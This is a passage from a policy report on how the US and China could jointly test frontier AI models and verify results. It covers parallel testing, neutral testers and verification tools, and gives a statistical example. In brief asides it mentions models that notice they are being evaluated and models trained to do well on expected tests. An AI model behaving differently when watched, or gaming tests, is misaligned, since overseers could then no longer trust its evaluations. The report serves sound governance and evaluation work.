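| Elicitation methods | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate | **Moderate to high.** General advice is safe, but the best techniques also improve products |
| Results on released models | Low | Low to moderate | Low | **Low for scores.** Full transcripts can contain dangerous details |
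| Results on unreleased models | Low to moderate | High | Moderate | **High.** A rival could learn how large the lead is and what is coming next |
| Access to weights | High if closed | High if closed | High if closed | **Very high for closed models**, since nobody can recall a copy; no added risk for open ones |

Testers can sometimes replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. A model that can follow a long laboratory procedure with a safe organism may be able to follow one with a pathogen. But the substitute may miss the hardest step, so each country would still need its own secret tests. The countries could tell each other how many secret tasks they used and how difficult they were, without sharing the tasks themselves.

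Rivals could also share results in more or less detail. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosures about a company's internal tests, from a simple statement of what it found to full transcripts. A government could likewise tell a rival that an unreleased model had crossed a danger threshold without revealing the score. But less detailed disclosures are easier to fake.

A good reporting format would also prevent some disputes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends distinguishing a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on. Without this distinction, results from a Chinese test of an American model with its filters on could seem comparable to results from an American test of a Chinese model without filters.

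### Five possible arrangements

| Arrangement | What crosses the border | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods | Documents and expert advice | It often wouldn't; either side could hide its best methods or describe ones it doesn't use |
| Parallel tests of one open-weight model | Harmless tasks, settings and scores | The other side could rerun the test on the same weights |
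| A neutral country or body as tester | Access to models, and perhaps test questions, go to the tester; findings come back | The released model might behave differently from the one the developer supplied |
| Mutual recognition of results | Certificates and test reports | Spot checks might reveal it, or an accident after release |
| Verified claims about closed models | A specific claim and evidence for it | The evidence would fail a technical check or conflict with an inspection |

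**Exchanging methods** has the widest support. The World Internet Conference report, led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, recommends starting by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations. AI Safety in China reports that one Chinese expert considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrower work, including exchanges on safety evaluation.

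In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes a technical working group that would meet regularly. She also wants experts to be able to meet online or in third countries, so they can speak openly without worrying that it will make future travel harder.

Talks about methods can be useful even if neither side trusts the other. Sheehan says that American officials couldn't just believe a Chinese claim to take a risk "very seriously", but that a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it. At the Brookings event he suggested discussing how to build test environments that keep a model contained, and how to test models that notice they are being evaluated. A delegation with no experience of these problems would struggle to answer detailed questions. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action,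 so a delegation could answer well even if its government does nothing.

The talks would also need agencies that can act on what they learn. Asia Society warns that without such agencies, support from the two presidents would produce "a channel rather than a process".

Parallel testing would give the two sides results to check. In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue that open-weight models are an unusually good subject for cooperation because researchers anywhere can inspect them. Both countries already test such models. CAISI has done so in the United States, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has examined 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper suggest a joint technical group that could eventually write shared standards for high-risk open models.

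Competing companies have tried something similar. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models in 2025. Each company needed access to the other's models, but neither had to hand over its tests. Both companies are American, so they could cooperate with much less political risk than a Chinese and an American institute would face. Allied institutes have also run joint exercises, which China and the United States could copy without China joining the allied institutes' network.

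### A worked example of parallel testing

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute agree on a large pool of harmless tasks, such as repairing faulty software. Each institute draws 200 tasks at random and gives the same open-weight model one attempt at each. The tasks are independent, unlike, for example, ten versions of the same 20 problems. The American institute reports 62% and the Chinese institute 55%.

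Both scores depend partly on luck, because another 200 tasks could be easier or harder. The standard error measures how much the gap between the scores would typically vary for this reason:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The gap of 7 points is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors. Even if the two institutes tested in exactly the same way, they would see a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. This is too little evidence to accuse anyone of cheating, but it doesn't show that the institutes agree. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 17 points, so their methods could still differ greatly.

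More tasks would help, but each institute would have to draw about 770 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 7 points.

A cheaper solution is for both institutes to use **the same 200 tasks**. Neither can then get an easier set by luck, and the comparison depends only on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the model passes 22 tasks only in the American test and eight only in the Chinese test. The gap is still 14 tasks, or 7 points, but the standard error is now much smaller:

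√(30 − 14² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

The gap is now about 2.6 standard errors. If the two setups were equally good, a split as uneven as 22 to eight would happen less than 2% of the time. The institutes can also examine 30 specific tasks, which is more useful than knowing only that their averages differ.

Using the same tasks helps less when the two sets of results often disagree. If the split were 47 to 33, the gap would still be 7 points, but the standard error would be 4.4 points, so the gap would again be within the noise. Some disagreement arises because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. The institutes could reduce this by giving the model several attempts at each task. They should also write the tasks after the developer publishes the weights, so that the developer can't have trained the model on them.

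Now suppose that the institutes draw separate tasks again, but the Chinese score is 45%. The gap of 17 points is about 3.5 standard errors, which chance alone would produce only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The institutes would have a good reason to investigate, starting with simple explanations:

- **The model.** They should confirm that both downloaded the same weights and ran them at the same numerical precision. An institute with fewer chips might have compressed the model to save memory.
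- **The setup.** Prompts, tools, time limits and token budgets can all change a score, as Z.ai's custom prompt did in CAISI's maths tests of GLM-5.2.
- **The scoring.** One institute might count a refusal as a failure while the other leaves it out. Each could mark a sample of the other's transcripts to find out.

If these checks don't explain the gap, the institutes can swap setups. If the Chinese institute then gets about 62% with the American software, and the American institute gets about 45% with the Chinese software, the software probably caused the gap and both institutes probably reported their results honestly. But if one of them can't reproduce the other's score with the same weights, tasks and software, somebody has made a serious mistake or misreported the result.

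The main advantage of open weights is that rivals can rerun each other's tests. An institute that exaggerates a foreign model's faults, or hides a domestic model's abilities, can expect its rival to check the results. Reruns can't show what either country's closed models can do, however. Matching scores on open models would show that both institutes can test competently, but not that either would report honestly on a closed model that only it can access.

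### A neutral tester or mutual recognition

A third party could test closed models without giving them to a rival government. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, proposes joint exercises in which researchers probe advanced models for misuse under academic or multilateral arrangements, with strict protection for intellectual property. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes in its plan an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes such an agency unlikely for now.

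Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests that a neutral technical body set safety standards covering cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would test models against these standards and issue certificates. The United States would require websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, to make sure that foreign open models had passed American safety certification. Beijing would probably not regard this requirement as neutral.

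During the smallpox campaign, the Soviet Union sent its vaccine to a Dutch laboratory, which shows that testing by a third country can work. But an AI tester would need access to closed models and dangerous questions, which are far more valuable to a spy than a vaccine sample. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it already brings Chinese and American researchers together, though it also belongs to the allied testing network. There may be few others, since a World Internet Conference study of 24 countries found that fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits.

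The tester would also depend on the developer's honesty. A company could supply a weaker version of its model, or one trained to do well on the expected tests. The tester could compare this version with the model the company later sells, but could not do this for a model the company keeps for internal use.

**Mutual recognition** would go further, because each government would accept the other's results instead of repeating the tests. A company could then enter both markets after a single evaluation. The World Internet Conference treats this as a later step for countries to "gradually explore". That seems right, because China's content standard and an American test of hacking skills measure such different things that a result on one could hardly replace a result on the other.

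It would also require the most trust, when each country suspects the other of using safety claims against it. Loke and Casper warn that both governments may be tempted to turn safety standards against each other. In a recent case Xiao describes, a Chinese national database reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. An American official might see this as protectionism, much as a Chinese official might see CAISI's report on DeepSeek, and neither would be eager to accept the other's certificates.

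### Verifying claims about closed models

In the last arrangement, a developer makes a specific claim, for instance that its model failed every task in an agreed test. It then provides evidence that the other side can check without receiving the model or relying on a certificate. Bucknall and colleagues favour research on such methods, and the IDAIS scientists called for it at their Venice meeting. Some of these methods are much closer to practical use than others.

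| Method | What it could show | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the weights | Two files contain exactly the same model | Ready; ordinary cryptography |
| On-site inspection | What equipment a data centre holds, and perhaps what it is running | Possible now, but very intrusive |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Where large data centres are | Well established, but unable to reveal a test score |
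| Sealed computing environment | How a secret model did on secret questions | Early demonstrations |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced a particular result | Demonstrated mainly on smaller models |
| Checks built into chips | How much computing a developer used, and possibly for what | At an early stage |
| Formal verification | A model will always meet a given specification | Far from ready for language models |

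A **digital fingerprint**, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in a model's weights changes the code. A developer could publish the fingerprint of a closed model without revealing the model. An inspector with access to the released version could later use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the version the testers had examined.

A **sealed computing environment**, often called a secure enclave, runs a program that nobody outside can read or alter. The developer loads its model, the tester loads its questions, and only the agreed results come out. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (July 2026) calls for "double-blind" tests, which this arrangement could provide. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that kept the test data private. Both governments would have to trust the hardware, and China might be reluctant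 to trust a US-designed chip.

A **zero-knowledge proof** can show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. It relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that the model with a given fingerprint achieved a given score. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it is impractical for a long evaluation of a frontier model.

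**Formal verification** is the most ambitious method because it means trying to prove that a system will always behave as specified. Bucknall and colleagues consider current techniques severely underdeveloped and inadequate for language models and complex agents.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace technical methods that don't work yet. Relying on access makes verification look more feasible technically but harder politically, because a government that won't exchange elicitation methods is unlikely to let its rival's inspectors into its largest data centres.

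*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how much checking a strict agreement might need. Under this draft treaty, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort alongside a joint body. As in Cold War arms control, each country could monitor the other with satellites and other remote sensing, and neither could interfere with the other's monitoring. An agreement to compare test scores wouldn't need such elaborate checking, because cheating on it would do much less damage.

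Combining verification methods is also difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, finds little clarity about how to make them cover each other's weak points without creating new ones. Many practical questions about implementing them remain largely unexamined.

Even perfect verification would confirm only the developer's claim. If the developer made little effort to bring out its model's abilities, a valid proof would confirm a misleadingly low score. A proof about one model also would not reveal a second, more dangerous model that the developer had not disclosed.
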